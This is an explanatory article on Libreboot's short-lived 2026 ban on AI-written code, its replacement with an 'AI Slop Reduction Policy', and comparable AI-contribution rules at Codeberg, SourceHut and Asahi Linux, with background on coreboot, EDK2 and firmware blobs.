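# Libreboot's AI Slop Reduction Policy and the dispute over AI-written code in free software

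## Libreboot and the projects it is built from

In October 2026 Libreboot, a free replacement for the firmware that starts a computer, banned AI-written code from its development. In November its founder, Leah Rowe, replaced the ban with an "AI Slop Reduction Policy". According to Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026), the policy aims to reduce AI-written code but does not promise to remove all of it.

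AI-written code is code that a language model produced wholly or mostly. If a person wrote or reworked a substantial part, "AI-assisted" is the better term. "AI slop" is a derogatory name for low-quality AI output, though some critics apply it to everything a model produces. Rowe's main reason for the change was that Libreboot takes most of its code from larger projects, which accept contributions made with AI. *Проект Libreboot отменил полный запрет на код, созданный при помощи AI* (2026), OpenNET's Russian report on the announcement, lists the Linux kernel, coreboot and EDK2 among them. Coreboot and EDK2 supply most of what Libreboot puts on a computer.

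### What firmware does, and why people replace it

Firmware is the first software the processor runs after power-on, and it is stored on a flash chip on the mainboard. Main memory does not work until the firmware has configured the memory controller, a step developers call "raminit". The firmware also configures the processor, brings up the screen, disks and other devices, and then runs a bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system. For decades PCs did this with a type of firmware called the BIOS. Its successor is UEFI, a standard that defines how bootloaders and operating systems call the firmware, for instance to draw on the screen before they have a graphics driver.

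Computer manufacturers normally supply firmware as a proprietary program. Even if everything on the disk is free software, which anyone may run, study, change and share, the machine may still start with a program that nobody outside the company can inspect. Libreboot's position is that "you should have control of your own computing" (Rowe, *Binary Blob Reduction Policy*, 2022). Rowe's history of the project's first ten years (2023) also describes Libreboot as more secure and generally more reliable than most vendor firmware.

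Replacing all of the vendor's code is hard because chip makers withhold much of the necessary documentation. A binary blob is a program that comes without source code, so users cannot practically study or change it. On some mainboards even coreboot needs blobs, most often to initialise memory or start the display. One way to get rid of them is reverse engineering, which means working out how a program or device functions without its source code or documentation. In 2014 Steve Shenton reverse-engineered the flash descriptor of the ThinkPad X200, a block of settings on the laptop's flash chip. He found bits in it that disable the Intel Management Engine, a separate processor inside Intel's chipsets that runs its own proprietary firmware. Rowe then wrote a tool that generates such a descriptor from scratch, and in January 2015 Libreboot could support the X200 without Intel's firmware for the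 Management Engine. Libreboot's contributors page also credits the coreboot developer Angel Pons with new memory-initialisation code for Intel's Haswell processors, which replaced an Intel blob on machines such as the ThinkPad T440p.

In its early years Libreboot followed the rules of the Free Software Foundation, the American organisation behind the GNU project, and allowed no blobs. It could therefore run on only a small part of the hardware that coreboot supported. In November 2022 Rowe replaced the ban with a blob reduction policy. Libreboot would still prefer free code, but would ship a vendor's raminit if the free version was too broken to use, because the user might otherwise go back to entirely proprietary firmware. "Some freedom is better than none," Rowe wrote. The name of the 2026 AI Slop Reduction Policy follows the same pattern.

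### A distribution of coreboot

coreboot began in 1999 under the name LinuxBIOS. Its code initialises the hardware and then starts a second program from the flash chip, the payload, which finds and starts the operating system. Several free programs can do that job:

- SeaBIOS provides the services of an old-style BIOS.
- GRUB is a bootloader familiar from Linux installations, which can also run straight from flash.
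- EDK2 is the open-source implementation of UEFI, and comes from a project called TianoCore.

To install coreboot on a particular laptop, a user has to choose a payload, configure everything for the exact mainboard, find any blobs the board needs and compile the result. According to Rowe's history, this takes fifteen or more commands, coreboot is a project for firmware developers, and in 2013 it offered nothing an ordinary user could have managed. Libreboot does this work in advance. Rowe compares it to Debian, which gathers programs from across the internet, builds them and publishes an installable operating system. Libreboot is a distribution of coreboot in the same sense. Its build system, lbmk, downloads each component's source code, applies Libreboot's patches (files describing small code changes), configures the components for a given board, compiles them and joins them into one image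 that can be written to the flash chip. Libreboot also publishes finished images for many boards, so most users don't need to run lbmk themselves.

In software, an upstream project writes code, and a downstream project takes it in and redistributes it. Libreboot is downstream of coreboot, EDK2, GRUB and SeaBIOS. It is generally not a fork, which is a separately maintained copy of a project's code. Libreboot's introduction to its code has a heading, "Not a coreboot fork!", and explains that the project periodically moves to the latest coreboot and keeps its custom patches to a minimum. This saves a lot of work, because people who maintain a fork must carry over every later correction themselves or write their own, while a distribution receives the corrections whenever it moves to a newer version.

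Libreboot could hardly work any other way with so few people. Rowe founded it in 2013 out of a business, now called Minifree, that sells computers with free firmware installed. Rowe is still the lead developer, working on every part of the project, and is also a maintainer, a person who reviews contributions and decides what to accept. The contributors' page lists more than fifty other people, but it covers the project's whole history and does not show who is active now. Some of them translated a few web pages or sent a single fix, and several left years ago. Mate Kukri, Nicholas Chin and Riku Viitanen, who are among the largest technical contributors, also contribute to coreboot. As of January 2025, Chin had done the work for every Dell Latitude laptop that Libreboot supported. Rowe appears to put everything together, with regular help from a handful of others. coreboot is far larger, with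 101 developers behind its June release alone (OpenNET, 2026).

### One change on its way to a laptop

A fix for the ThinkPad X280, a Lenovo laptop that Libreboot added in October 2026, shows how code gets into coreboot. At one point coreboot's source code for this laptop would not compile, and a contributor corrected a single file. Contributors send such changes to Gerrit, the website where coreboot's developers review each other's work. Once the reviewers are satisfied, they merge the change into coreboot, where it gets a permanent identifier.

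The X280 correction does not reach Libreboot immediately, because lbmk's configuration names one exact revision of coreboot, and lbmk uses that revision until somebody names a later one. Rowe updates the revision by hand. On 20 January 2026, for example, Rowe moved the project to coreboot as it stood on 14 January and listed the upstream changes that came with it, according to Libreboot's records. The X280 correction appears in a list of upstream changes that Libreboot took in, along with camera settings for two Chromebooks and an update to the version of EDK2 that coreboot uses by default. From then on, lbmk downloads the corrected coreboot, applies Libreboot's patches, compiles the code for the X280 and adds a payload. When the next release comes out, the owner of an X280 can download the image, which includes code from people who may never have had any contact with Libreboot, and write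 it to the flash chip with a program called flashprog.

Each time Libreboot updates to a newer coreboot revision, it takes in everything coreboot has merged since the previous one. Libreboot's log shows that Rowe made such updates in April, July and December 2025 and in January and February 2026. Rowe can exclude a single change only by reverting it, which means undoing it after coreboot has accepted it. Libreboot must then keep its own patch for that change and check that the patch still applies after every later update. Rowe can also revert a whole update, but that loses the good changes along with the bad. Rowe did this in 2026, adopting a new coreboot revision on 23 April and reverting it on 19 May, according to the log.

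Libreboot sometimes uses code before coreboot has approved it. For the OptiPlex 3050 Micro, a small Dell desktop computer, Libreboot first took the code from Gerrit while it was under review, then switched to the official version after coreboot merged it, according to Libreboot (2024). Some work also comes to Libreboot directly from the person who wrote it. In February 2026, Rowe added ThinkPad X270 support written by a developer named Kat Inskip. The log lists that entry under Rowe's name too, so it is a better record of who accepts code than of who wrote it.

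### Release 26.10

On 15 October 2026, Libreboot published release 26.10, which included the ban on AI. The release's technical changes made the project depend more on other people's code.

The larger change was the move to EDK2. Rowe had long refused to ship it, so Libreboot offered GRUB and SeaBIOS instead. The 2023 history calls TianoCore "bloat" and the UEFI standard redundant, arguing that more code means more bugs and that Linux and the BSD systems can run without any firmware services. Libreboot 26.10 made EDK2 the default on all Intel and AMD boards with at least 4 MB of flash memory, as Pixel Magazine's *Libreboot 26.10 traz UEFI completo e suporte para mais 233 Chromebooks* (2026) reported. GRUB and SeaBIOS remained available from a menu inside EDK2. Among the benefits of the switch, Linuxiac's *Libreboot 26.10 Adds UEFI Support, Expands Hardware Compatibility* (2026) mentions support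 for Windows 10 and 11 and for newer graphics cards, and a setup screen that remembers its settings. The switch also added a large component that Libreboot's developers do not write. They use the version prepared by MrChromebox, another coreboot distribution, which specialises in Chromebooks, so a change to EDK2 can pass through two other projects before it reaches Libreboot.

Rowe (2026), in *Libreboot 26.10 "Ominous Olive" released! With full UEFI support*, announced support for 233 Chromebooks, all imported from the MrChromebox distribution with a program that Rowe wrote to convert its configurations into lbmk's format. The figure is slightly too high because it includes nine Purism computers, which are not Chromebooks and which OpenNET's *Выпуск загрузочной прошивки Libreboot 26.10 с добавлением поддержки 239 устройств* (2026) lists separately. Rowe had tested only one of the configurations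 and released all of them as source code only, so users had to compile the firmware themselves. Rowe stresses in the release notes that the Chromebook support is "NOT a fork of MrChromebox". Libreboot treats that project as its upstream for these machines and means to stay as close to it as possible.

To make the import work, Rowe changed lbmk so it could use any number of upstream versions of the same component. Most boards still use ordinary coreboot, and the Chromebooks use MrChromebox's version. A group of older AMD server and workstation boards moved to the 15h.org project's fork, which had fixed many faults in memory and processor start-up.

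The next release followed on 12 November. Linuxiac's *Libreboot 26.11 Released with Full UEFI Support, Drops GRUB Payload* (2026) reports that nearly all boards now ship with EDK2 alone. Some Chromebooks had failed to boot with 26.10 because of Libreboot's changes, and Libreboot fixed this by restoring the configurations to match MrChromebox's. Any departure from upstream carries this kind of risk on hardware that Libreboot's own developers have mostly not tested.

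### How AI-written code gets in

A contributor may send Libreboot a patch that a language model wrote. Rowe has direct control over these patches and can ask questions, demand changes or refuse them. The October ban addressed them through AGENTS.md, a file that Rowe added to lbmk and described as the most important change in the release. An AGENTS.md file is a text file in a code repository that contains instructions for AI coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read a project's files, edit them and run commands. Many agents load the file into the model's instructions before they begin. Projects generally use it for practical instructions, such as how to compile the code and which tests to run, but Libreboot used it to prohibit any use of AI in preparing changes. The file cannot enforce this rule, because an agent's software may not load it, a model may not follow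 it, and somebody can copy code from a chatbot that has not received it. It does notify human contributors of the rule.

The file has no effect on code that arrives from upstream. coreboot accepts AI-assisted work, and Libreboot receives that work when Rowe moves it to a newer coreboot revision. For example, *Porting the ThinkPad x61 to coreboot* (Heymans, 2026) recounts how the developer Arthur Heymans became interested in coreboot after wanting to try Libreboot on a ThinkPad X60. Heymans later used AI to adapt coreboot to the X60's successor, the X61, which coreboot included in its June 2026 release. Libreboot 26.10 uses coreboot as of 18 September, so its source code is recent enough to contain this work, although OpenNET's list of the hardware that the release supports does not include the X61. How much AI-written code a user runs depends on the board, because lbmk compiles only what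 each board needs. Code for one laptop is left out of the image for another, but a change to code that all boards share ends up in every image.

Libreboot can also adopt an entire program built with AI. ReBIOS is a free compatibility module that works with EDK2 and lets a UEFI machine start older operating systems that expect a BIOS, such as Windows XP. According to OpenNET's account of Rowe's announcement, almost all the changes in its history involved AI, but Rowe praised the quality of its maintenance. Since release 26.11, lbmk can build ReBIOS into an image, but the standard images do not contain it, so users who want it have to add it when compiling Libreboot themselves.

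## The October ban and the November policy that replaced it

Rowe announced Libreboot's AI ban on 15 October 2026 in the notes for release 26.10, and by 21 November news sites were reporting that Rowe had dropped it.

### The ban

Rowe mentioned the ban first in the release, before the 233 Chromebooks and the new default payload, but spent only two sentences on it. Rowe called it a "strongly anti-AI policy" and the most important change.

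Rowe gave the reasons in AGENTS.md. According to OpenNET, which described the file the day after the release, Rowe considered AI infrastructure economically unsustainable and objected to a narrow group of people controlling the technology. Rowe also argued that AI tools make programmers duller and erode their professional skills, turning even talented specialists into dependent and incompetent consumers.

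These reasons are about the AI industry and its effect on the people who use its products, not the quality of AI-written code, so they apply to a correct patch as much as to a faulty one. They are consistent with a ban on any use, with no exception for good code or experienced developers. But they don't help decide what to do about AI-written code that other projects have already merged.

Other free software developers wanted strict rules too. In July, members of Codeberg, the site that hosts lbmk's source code, had voted by more than two to one to ban AI-built projects (Holwerda, 2026, *Codeberg's programmer user base overwhelmingly votes to ban slopcoded projects*).

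### The reversal

Rowe explained the change in an essay on Libreboot's website. The page is named "clankers", a derogatory slang word for robots and AI systems. OpenNET reported on the essay on 21 November and Linuxiac on 22 November.

It is unclear whether Rowe removed the ban and published the essay at the same time or wrote the essay afterwards. In *Libreboot po měsíci končí s anti-AI politikou, FFmpeg 9.1 s řadou vylepšení*, a weekly news roundup for the Czech site Root.cz, Ježek describes the removal and gives Rowe's reasons but mentions neither an essay nor a new policy. He refers readers to the Linux news site Phoronix. OpenNET and Linuxiac describe the end of the ban and the new approach together.

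The reports also differ on when the ban began. Linuxiac attributes it to release 26.11, which must be a mistake because Rowe had already announced the ban in the notes for 26.10. Linuxiac may have made the error because 26.11 was the current version when it wrote its article.

### Why Rowe gave up the ban

Libreboot's developers still oppose the use of AI, according to OpenNET, and Ježek reports that Rowe still believes in the anti-AI policy but will not enforce it. Rowe's view of how much a small project can do has changed.

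OpenNET reports that Libreboot would have to maintain forks of both coreboot and EDK2 to remove their AI-written code, and that it lacks the resources to do so. Linuxiac reports that Libreboot admits it already distributes firmware containing such code.

A full ban would also have conflicted with Libreboot's aim of staying close to its upstream projects, because each AI-written change Rowe removed would have made Libreboot's code differ more from theirs.

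Rowe also concluded that a refusal by Libreboot alone would have little effect elsewhere. According to OpenNET's summary of the essay, stopping the spread of AI would take a mass refusal of AI-written code, promoted by large projects such as the Linux kernel, and this isn't happening. Libreboot would therefore be the only one harmed by its refusal, while everyone else carried on as before.

This is a good argument against a ban meant to change the industry, but a weaker one against a ban meant to protect Libreboot's own contributors. If using AI tools makes programmers lose their skills, as Rowe argued in October, then someone who uses a chatbot to write a Libreboot patch will lose them regardless of the Linux kernel's rules.

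Finally, Rowe did not want to be a hypocrite. According to Ježek, Rowe removed the ban after seeing that the state of the upstream projects would force Libreboot to add many exceptions to it. For example, Libreboot would have rejected a volunteer's patch because a language model wrote it, but the volunteer could have sent the same patch to coreboot instead. If coreboot had merged it, Libreboot would have shipped it with the next update.

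Rowe could have avoided this contradiction by keeping the rule only for patches that people send directly to Libreboot and stating openly that it did not cover upstream code. The office suite LibreOffice did something similar in the same week. In *Updated (and more restrictive) policy for LLM usage in LibreOffice development*, Saunders (2026) announced stricter rules for the project's own development but conceded that its dependencies and compilers contain AI-assisted code. But even a narrow ban would have shut out some work that Rowe wanted.

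### What Libreboot still opposes and what it accepts

Rowe still wants less AI-written code in Libreboot. Linuxiac lists selective reverts, human rewrites and other, unspecified measures as ways to reduce it. The reports mention no target or deadline and don't list the changes Rowe means to remove.

The essay repeats the October complaint about lost skills. It adds that maintainers spend hours reviewing worthless AI-written patches and that AI companies' web scrapers overload the servers of free software projects, according to OpenNET.

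Libreboot may nevertheless accept useful code that its developers suspect is AI-written. According to OpenNET's account of the essay, Rowe considers AI justified for analysing and reverse-engineering binary blobs if it greatly speeds up work on a free replacement and a developer who understands the subject fully controls the process. OpenNET reports that Libreboot will also accept AI-assisted changes from trustworthy professionals who use AI to speed up development that would be too much for one person, take responsibility for the code and understand every line of it. Rowe's example is Arthur Heymans, who adapted coreboot to the ThinkPad X61.

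These conditions depend heavily on who the contributor is. A newcomer has not earned any trust, so a good first patch may not be enough. Rowe also cannot check all of them by reading the code. A reviewer can compile a patch and see whether the laptop starts, but has to question the contributor to find out whether they understand every line.

Rowe treats the origin of code as secondary to the freedom it gives users, as long as the code is open and works as it should. Rowe therefore considers free code written with AI better than having only proprietary blobs, and points out that the companies behind those blobs may have used AI too. A user who rejects AI-written free firmware and keeps the manufacturer's version may still be running AI-written code, without being able to inspect it.

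This argument works only if the alternative to AI-written code is a blob. It gives Libreboot no reason to accept such code if a person has written free code that does the same job, or if users can manage without the feature. The reports describe three decisions that show how Rowe applies the policy, each with a different alternative.

### Battery thresholds on ThinkPads

Rowe removed a feature that depended on an AI-generated fix: support for thinkpad_acpi, a Linux driver for functions specific to ThinkPads. Among other things, the driver lets the operating system set charge thresholds, the battery levels at which the laptop starts and stops charging. Some people who keep their laptop plugged in stop it charging at around 80%, because a battery kept full wears out sooner.

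The driver loads only if it recognises the laptop, and this check can fail when the laptop runs coreboot. Karlsen (2026), in *Lenovo T580 missing charging threshold*, reported to coreboot that thinkpad_acpi did not load by default on a ThinkPad T580, so the charging thresholds were missing. Karlsen saw the same fault under Debian, Fedora and Arch Linux, and with both the EDK2 and SeaBIOS payloads. Forcing the driver to load with a command solved the problem.

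According to Linuxiac, upstream support for this driver caused problems with Bluetooth and WWAN, the laptop's mobile-broadband connection. An AI-generated fix resolved the problems, and Rowe then reverted the support. Libreboot users lost automatic configuration of charge thresholds. They can still set the thresholds by hand with ectool, which changes settings in the embedded controller, the chip that manages functions such as battery charging.

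Linuxiac describes only the fix as AI-generated. A person may have written all of the original feature, which Rowe removed along with the fix. Rowe could instead have shipped the feature with its faults, accepted the fix, or written a different one. Writing a different fix would have been the kind of rewrite the new policy allows for, and users would have kept their thresholds, but reverting was probably less work.

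Linuxiac presents the revert as an example of the new policy but does not report why Rowe chose it over a rewrite. Some maintainers would have dropped such a troublesome feature even with no objection to AI, so the revert is only moderate evidence of how strictly Rowe will apply the policy.

### Intel's blobs on the ThinkPad T480

Rowe is inclined to accept new code for Kaby Lake, a generation of Intel processors found in laptops such as the ThinkPad T480. Coreboot starts these machines using Intel's Firmware Support Package, a set of binary blobs that initialise the memory and other hardware.

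An earlier obstacle on these laptops was Intel's Boot Guard, which makes a computer reject firmware the manufacturer has not signed. Arthur Heymans says someone found a workaround, called deguard, for this generation of chips, and that this was the reason for buying a T480. Libreboot now runs on the T480, but the owner still depends on Intel's package.

Coreboot developers are working to replace the package with free code. They have to work out which values Intel's program writes to the hardware, in what order, and how it reacts to the results. They do this from the program's compiled instructions, which lack the comments and most of the names that make source code readable. A language model can go through large amounts of this material and suggest what each part does, and a developer can then test the suggestions on a real laptop.

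According to Linuxiac, Rowe suspects that the developers used AI tools in this way but acknowledges that nobody has confirmed it. Rowe intends to include the code in an upcoming release if it is good enough.

This makes it hard to apply the policy's condition that a competent developer must control any use of AI in reverse engineering, because nobody can check how a developer used AI without first establishing that they used it. Rowe could ask the developers, but the reports do not mention any plan to make acceptance depend on their answer. For now, acceptance depends on the quality of the finished code.

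It is a reasonable test. If Libreboot refused the new code because AI may have helped to write it, T480 owners would keep running a proprietary program.

### ReBIOS

AI was undoubtedly used in developing ReBIOS, the compatibility module for older operating systems. Linuxiac reports that Libreboot still recommends ReBIOS as an alternative to proprietary modules. According to OpenNET, Rowe finds the code professional and notes that the project fixes reported bugs promptly.

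However, Libreboot 26.10 already included another alternative to proprietary modules, CSMWrap, which runs the free program SeaBIOS from inside EDK2 so that users keep the BIOS compatibility of earlier releases. The Rowe release notes have a section on CSMWrap's known problems, so ReBIOS may work better. That would be a reason to recommend ReBIOS for its quality, but users would still not have had to choose between AI-written code and a proprietary module.

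The standard images leave out ReBIOS, so people who object to AI-written code can easily avoid it. None of the reports gives the use of AI as the reason for leaving it out.

### Looking for a single rule

One possible rule is that Libreboot accepts AI-written code only when it replaces proprietary code. This fits the Kaby Lake work and the thinkpad_acpi decision, because the AI-generated fix for thinkpad_acpi did not replace a blob. It also fits Heymans's X61 port, because without a port the laptop would start with the manufacturer's firmware. It fits ReBIOS poorly, because Libreboot already had CSMWrap. It does not explain the AI-written changes in coreboot and EDK2 that replace nothing proprietary, which Rowe keeps because removing them all would take too much work.

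Perhaps Libreboot gives more weight to the contributor, accepting AI-assisted code from trusted professionals and refusing it from everyone else. Linuxiac does not report who produced the thinkpad_acpi fix, so this could explain that decision. It might explain ReBIOS too, but prompt bug fixes show only that somebody maintains the code, and Rowe required the contributor to understand every line. The reports on Kaby Lake mention the quality of the code but not its developers' standing.

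Rowe's decisions make more sense as trade-offs. Rowe leaves out AI-written code when that is easy and users lose little, and accepts it when excluding it would deprive users of freedom or useful functions, or would take more work than the project can manage. Reverting the thinkpad_acpi support removed a convenience, but users could still set the thresholds by hand. Refusing the Kaby Lake code would keep Intel's blobs in use.

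ReBIOS is still the hardest to explain. Somebody had to change lbmk before it could build ReBIOS into an image, so Libreboot could have excluded it by doing nothing. Rowe must therefore have thought the module useful enough to add, even though it was written almost entirely with AI. If the policy's only purpose had been to minimise AI-written code, Libreboot would have left ReBIOS out.

No report attributes this way of weighing things to Rowe, and a contributor could not use it to predict what Libreboot will accept. Someone with a useful AI-assisted patch that replaces no blob would have to ask, whereas the October ban would have ruled the patch out. The new policy matches what Libreboot ships much better than the ban did, but it leaves far more to Rowe's judgement.

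### The precedent of 2022

Rowe had replaced a ban with a reduction policy once before, when Libreboot gave up its rule against binary blobs in November 2022. *Binary blob minimalisation policy* (Rowe, 2022), another version of the announcement, described the old rule as "scrapped, entirely" and set the goal of supporting every system that coreboot supports. In the policy now on Libreboot's site, Rowe promises each user as much software freedom as possible on whatever hardware the project supports.

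The similar names suggest that Rowe had this precedent in mind, but OpenNET, Linuxiac and Ježek do not report that Rowe compared the two policies.

Both times, Rowe dropped the prohibition but kept the preference behind it. The project did remove blobs after 2022. Libreboot later wrote that it still preferred few or no blobs, and gave the example of a memory-initialisation blob it had recently removed. In release 26.10, Rowe used free memory-initialisation code on Chromebooks with Haswell processors, where MrChromebox uses a blob.

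As in the thinkpad_acpi decision, Rowe accepted a loss of function to keep out unwanted code when refusing a blob for some older AMD boards. Release 26.10 can run EDK2 on these boards, but EDK2 needs a graphics mode that the free code cannot set up on their built-in graphics chip. The manufacturer's graphics blob could set it up, but Rowe will not use it. The EDK2 images for these boards are therefore meant for computers with a separate graphics card.

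Blobs are much easier to track than AI-written code because the developers know which boards need them. AI-written code looks like any other source code, and Rowe cannot be sure whether the Kaby Lake work contains any.

Lasting progress is also easier to make against blobs than against AI-written code. When a developer writes a free replacement for a blob, every board that used it needs one fewer. But each update from coreboot can bring in more AI-written code, so Rowe could revert several such changes in a year and Libreboot could still end up with more of it than before.

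The two policies can also conflict, and the Kaby Lake work may be an example. If the developers did use AI, Libreboot must accept more AI-written code to remove Intel's blobs from the T480. Rowe is ready to include the work, which suggests that removing blobs takes priority.

People who preferred the strict rule on blobs can still use Canoeboot, a version of Libreboot that Rowe also maintains. Canoeboot follows the GNU Free System Distribution Guidelines, which require a system to consist entirely of free software. In *extreme cleanup / grandiose gesture*, Rowe wrote, "I forked my own project," and explained that the two projects stay roughly in sync and often publish releases on the same day. *Binary Blob Extermination Policy* (Rowe, 2025) describes Canoeboot's approach as "in stark contrast" to Libreboot's.

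In a 2023 version of Libreboot's blob policy, Rowe calls Canoeboot "vastly inferior" to Libreboot and presents it as an example of what Libreboot would be without the policy. The strict rule allows only a handful of the mainboards that coreboot supports, and some of these need extra patches to work reliably. One patch repairs SpeedStep, Intel's system for adjusting processor speed, on the ThinkPad X200 and T400 by undoing a coreboot change.

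The reports on the AI policy don't mention an edition of Libreboot without AI-written code, which would be harder to produce than Canoeboot. Rowe can make Canoeboot by leaving out the blobs and the boards that need them. Leaving out boards would not remove AI-written changes from the code that all boards share, so Rowe would again need forks of coreboot and EDK2. Canoeboot probably contains such changes too, because it also builds on coreboot and its strict rule is about proprietary software, not AI-written code.

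## The case for refusing AI-written code altogether

Rowe dropped Libreboot's ban partly because too few other projects were refusing AI-written code, though some were. Codeberg, the non-profit that hosts Libreboot's code, changed its rules in July 2026 to keep out projects written mostly by AI. SourceHut, another code host, adopted a stricter rule that took effect in September. Asahi Linux, which adapts Linux to Macs with Apple's own processors, forbids AI in every contribution.

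### Codeberg's two votes

Codeberg runs a website where free software projects store their code, report faults and review changes, much as others do on Microsoft's GitHub. Its members decide its rules. In 2026 they debated two motions on AI at their annual assembly and then had 14 days to vote, ending on 22 July. Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl (2026), in *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*, announced on Codeberg's blog that both had passed. (FLOSS is short for free/libre and open-source software, and an LLM is a large language model.)

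The first motion commits Codeberg not to train language models on its users' code or data. It also calls such technologies "incompatible with responsibly creating and maintaining free & open source software". The promise binds only Codeberg, and AI companies can still copy public code from the site.

The second motion was more controversial and passed by 358 votes to 144, with 14 abstentions. About half of the active members voted, which Codeberg considers a high turnout, so a little over a third of the active membership supported the rule. The motion added a clause to the terms of use, which Borisov quotes in full in *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI*. Users "must not share projects that mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools, with Claude and OpenAI Codex named as examples. The stated reasons are that such projects have "an unclear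 copyright status" and "little safeguards to ensure that they do not include harmful code".

The clause restricts which projects Codeberg will host, but a project can accept some AI-written code and stay. It is therefore narrower than Holwerda's report of a complete ban on "slopcoded" projects suggests. Libreboot's October ban was much stricter than anything Codeberg required, so Rowe could drop it without moving the project elsewhere.

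### What "mostly" means in practice

The clause gives no way to measure a project's share of AI-written code and, as Borisov points out, makes no exception for code that a person has since reviewed. According to informal guidelines that Codeberg published with the announcement, a project is unlikely to be affected if it has an active community that maintains it, or a significant history from before language models. Maintainers who knowingly accept AI-written patches from other people are also safe, as long as the project doesn't otherwise use AI heavily. Codeberg discourages small AI-written experiments and personal scripts but will probably tolerate them.

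The projects that may have to leave Codeberg include those that AI agents create autonomously, those that people write and maintain with heavy use of AI, and those that use far more storage or computing time than their developers could have needed working by hand. Codeberg's list also includes users who send AI-written contributions to a project that prohibits them. While Libreboot's ban was in force, Rowe could presumably have asked Codeberg's moderators for help with anyone who kept breaking it.

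The guidelines would be hard to apply to ReBIOS, the compatibility module that Libreboot recommends. Its heavy use of AI would count against it, but its prompt bug fixes might count as the active maintenance that Codeberg wants to protect. Codeberg does not have to decide, because the developers keep ReBIOS on GitHub.

Codeberg promised not to delete projects in bulk or put much effort into automatic scanning. Open Source For You, a technology magazine, reports that moderators will enforce the rule by hand, case by case, relying partly on users to flag projects. There seem to be no public reports of Codeberg removing a project under the rule, although the removal of an obscure project would probably go unreported.

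The rule may work mainly by discouraging people from uploading such projects. Several programmers expected this in *Codeberg new LLM policy*, a forum discussion among users of the Zig programming language, though one thought the rule would change little because people who choose Codeberg already tend to avoid AI. At least one developer, Jarkko Sakkinen, has sorted projects to fit the policy, keeping plugins for an AI tool on GitHub and handwritten projects on Codeberg. Sakkinen also asked Codeberg about a harder case, an operating system assembled by hand over five months and meant to run language models. The clause would allow it because a person wrote it, but under the guidelines, projects closely tied to language models may be unwelcome.

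### Why Codeberg's members object

Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues begin with the cost of hosting. Codeberg relies on donations and owns its servers, and it blames AI for a steep rise in hardware prices. A type of drive that once cost €700 now costs €3,700. A single developer with an AI agent can generate as much activity as a large team. Every change may set off automated builds and tests on Codeberg's machines, and frequent releases take up storage. Codeberg has seen projects with one developer and almost no users consume as many resources as some of its largest community projects. Scraper traffic, which Rowe also complained about, adds to the load.

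This argument would equally justify a limit on storage and computing time. A wasteful project uses the same amount of Codeberg's resources whether a person or an AI wrote it. AI-written projects can also use very little, and the guidelines' tolerance of small experiments reflects this.

Another argument, more specific to AI, is that it weakens collaboration. Free software has depended on people finding a program that almost does what they need, improving it and sending the improvement back. With a language model, it may be easier to generate a new program for one's own use, which nobody else will maintain. Maintainers of shared projects also receive more low-effort patches, which makes them suspicious. Codeberg has seen people accused of using AI when they had done the work themselves, while others told their models to hide the signs. Contributing becomes slower and less pleasant, so more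 people work alone with a model and shared projects lose more contributors.

Codeberg describes the cycle from experience and gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how far it has gone. A ban could also make part of the cycle worse by giving contributors a reason to hide their use of AI and maintainers a reason to look for it. The loss of shared work is harder to dismiss, because even if every generated program worked perfectly, people would have less need of each other's programs.

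### SourceHut's stricter rule

SourceHut (2026) cited Codeberg's decision when it announced its own on 27 August. From 10 September, its terms prohibited "original content written with or which facilitates the use of LLMs" or other generative AI. The rule covers bug reports and emails as well as code, and it excludes programs with generative AI features even if they were written by hand. Developers may still ask a model questions or have it review their work if they write the code themselves.

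SourceHut's staff made the decision after discussing it with users, and they describe their reasons as mainly political and ethical. Their biggest concern is the climate, because they expect planned AI infrastructure to need about as much electricity as India uses. They also object to the low-paid labour behind the models and to the wealth and power that AI companies are gathering. They admit that language models find real bugs, including security bugs, and that many programmers get good results from them.

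That admission makes their case stronger, because an objection based only on bad code would weaken as models improved. Better models would not resolve objections to the industry's power or its electricity use, and could make both problems worse by attracting more users. Rowe's October complaint about a narrow group of people controlling the technology was the same kind of objection.

SourceHut also had to deal with upstream code, the problem that defeated Libreboot's ban. It chose the word "original" so that developers could keep copies of the Linux kernel, which contains AI-assisted code, on the site. Existing projects that have used AI may stay if they stop using it. SourceHut relies on users' honesty and will not use automated detection, but it will suspend users it catches lying.

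### Asahi Linux's total prohibition

Asahi Linux calls all large language models "Slop Generators", whatever the quality of their output. Its board declares their use in any contribution "expressly forbidden". Anyone who submits code or documentation made largely with AI, or bases engineering decisions on it, gets one warning. A second offence brings an immediate and permanent ban from the project and all its discussion spaces.

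The board's main argument is legal. It says that models can reproduce passages of their training data almost word for word, and that more specialised questions make this more likely. The general copyright dispute affects every free project, but Asahi Linux also has to avoid leaked Apple material. Apple does not publish documentation for the hardware, so the developers have to reverse-engineer it, and they already refuse leaked documents and Apple's internal repair tools. A model may have been trained on such material and could reproduce some of it for a contributor who had no idea where it came from. The board adds that a free software project could not afford a lawsuit in an American court.

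Rowe's November policy for Libreboot treats reverse engineering as one of the best reasons to use AI. Asahi Linux considers AI most dangerous there, because a model would have had so few legitimate sources to learn from. Rowe's condition that a competent developer must control the process doesn't fully address this worry. An expert can test whether a suggested setting works on a real laptop, but the test won't show whether the setting was leaked.

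However, the board gives no example of a model reproducing Apple's secrets. It argues that leaked material in the training data is "not impossible" and then treats its reproduction as likely, which does not follow. The argument is stronger as a case for caution, because even a small chance of a ruinous lawsuit may be too much for a project with little money. It also applies less to a model that analyses the manufacturer's program directly than to one that relies on its training data.

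The other arguments are more general. Asahi Linux objects to the energy, water, land and minerals that AI consumes, and says that language models cannot reason or recognise what they do not know. It also questions why anyone would use one, since people without expertise cannot tell when the answer is wrong and experts should not need to ask.

This argument overlooks that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. An expert may need weeks to work out what an undocumented part of a chip does but only an afternoon to test a suggestion. The claim that models cannot reason is also hard to reconcile with the security bugs that even SourceHut credits them with finding. Asahi Linux makes a stronger argument about beginners, who may submit a plausible patch without being able to answer a reviewer's questions about it.

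### Why refusal depends on numbers

Free software projects build on each other, so a decision by one affects the others. If coreboot and EDK2 refused AI-written code, Libreboot could refuse it too with little extra work, since most of what it distributes would already be free of it. Each upstream project that accepts AI-written code makes more work for anyone downstream who wants to avoid it.

A developer whose AI-written patch Libreboot turns down can offer it to coreboot, but would have nowhere to take it if every project in the chain refused such code. One participant in the Zig discussion argued that the more developers use AI tools, the more code AI companies will want to collect for training, so only a total rejection could protect human collaboration. Creative Commons' *Avoiding generative AI development tools* (2025) lists "responsibility and solidarity" among its technology team's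 reasons for avoiding these tools.

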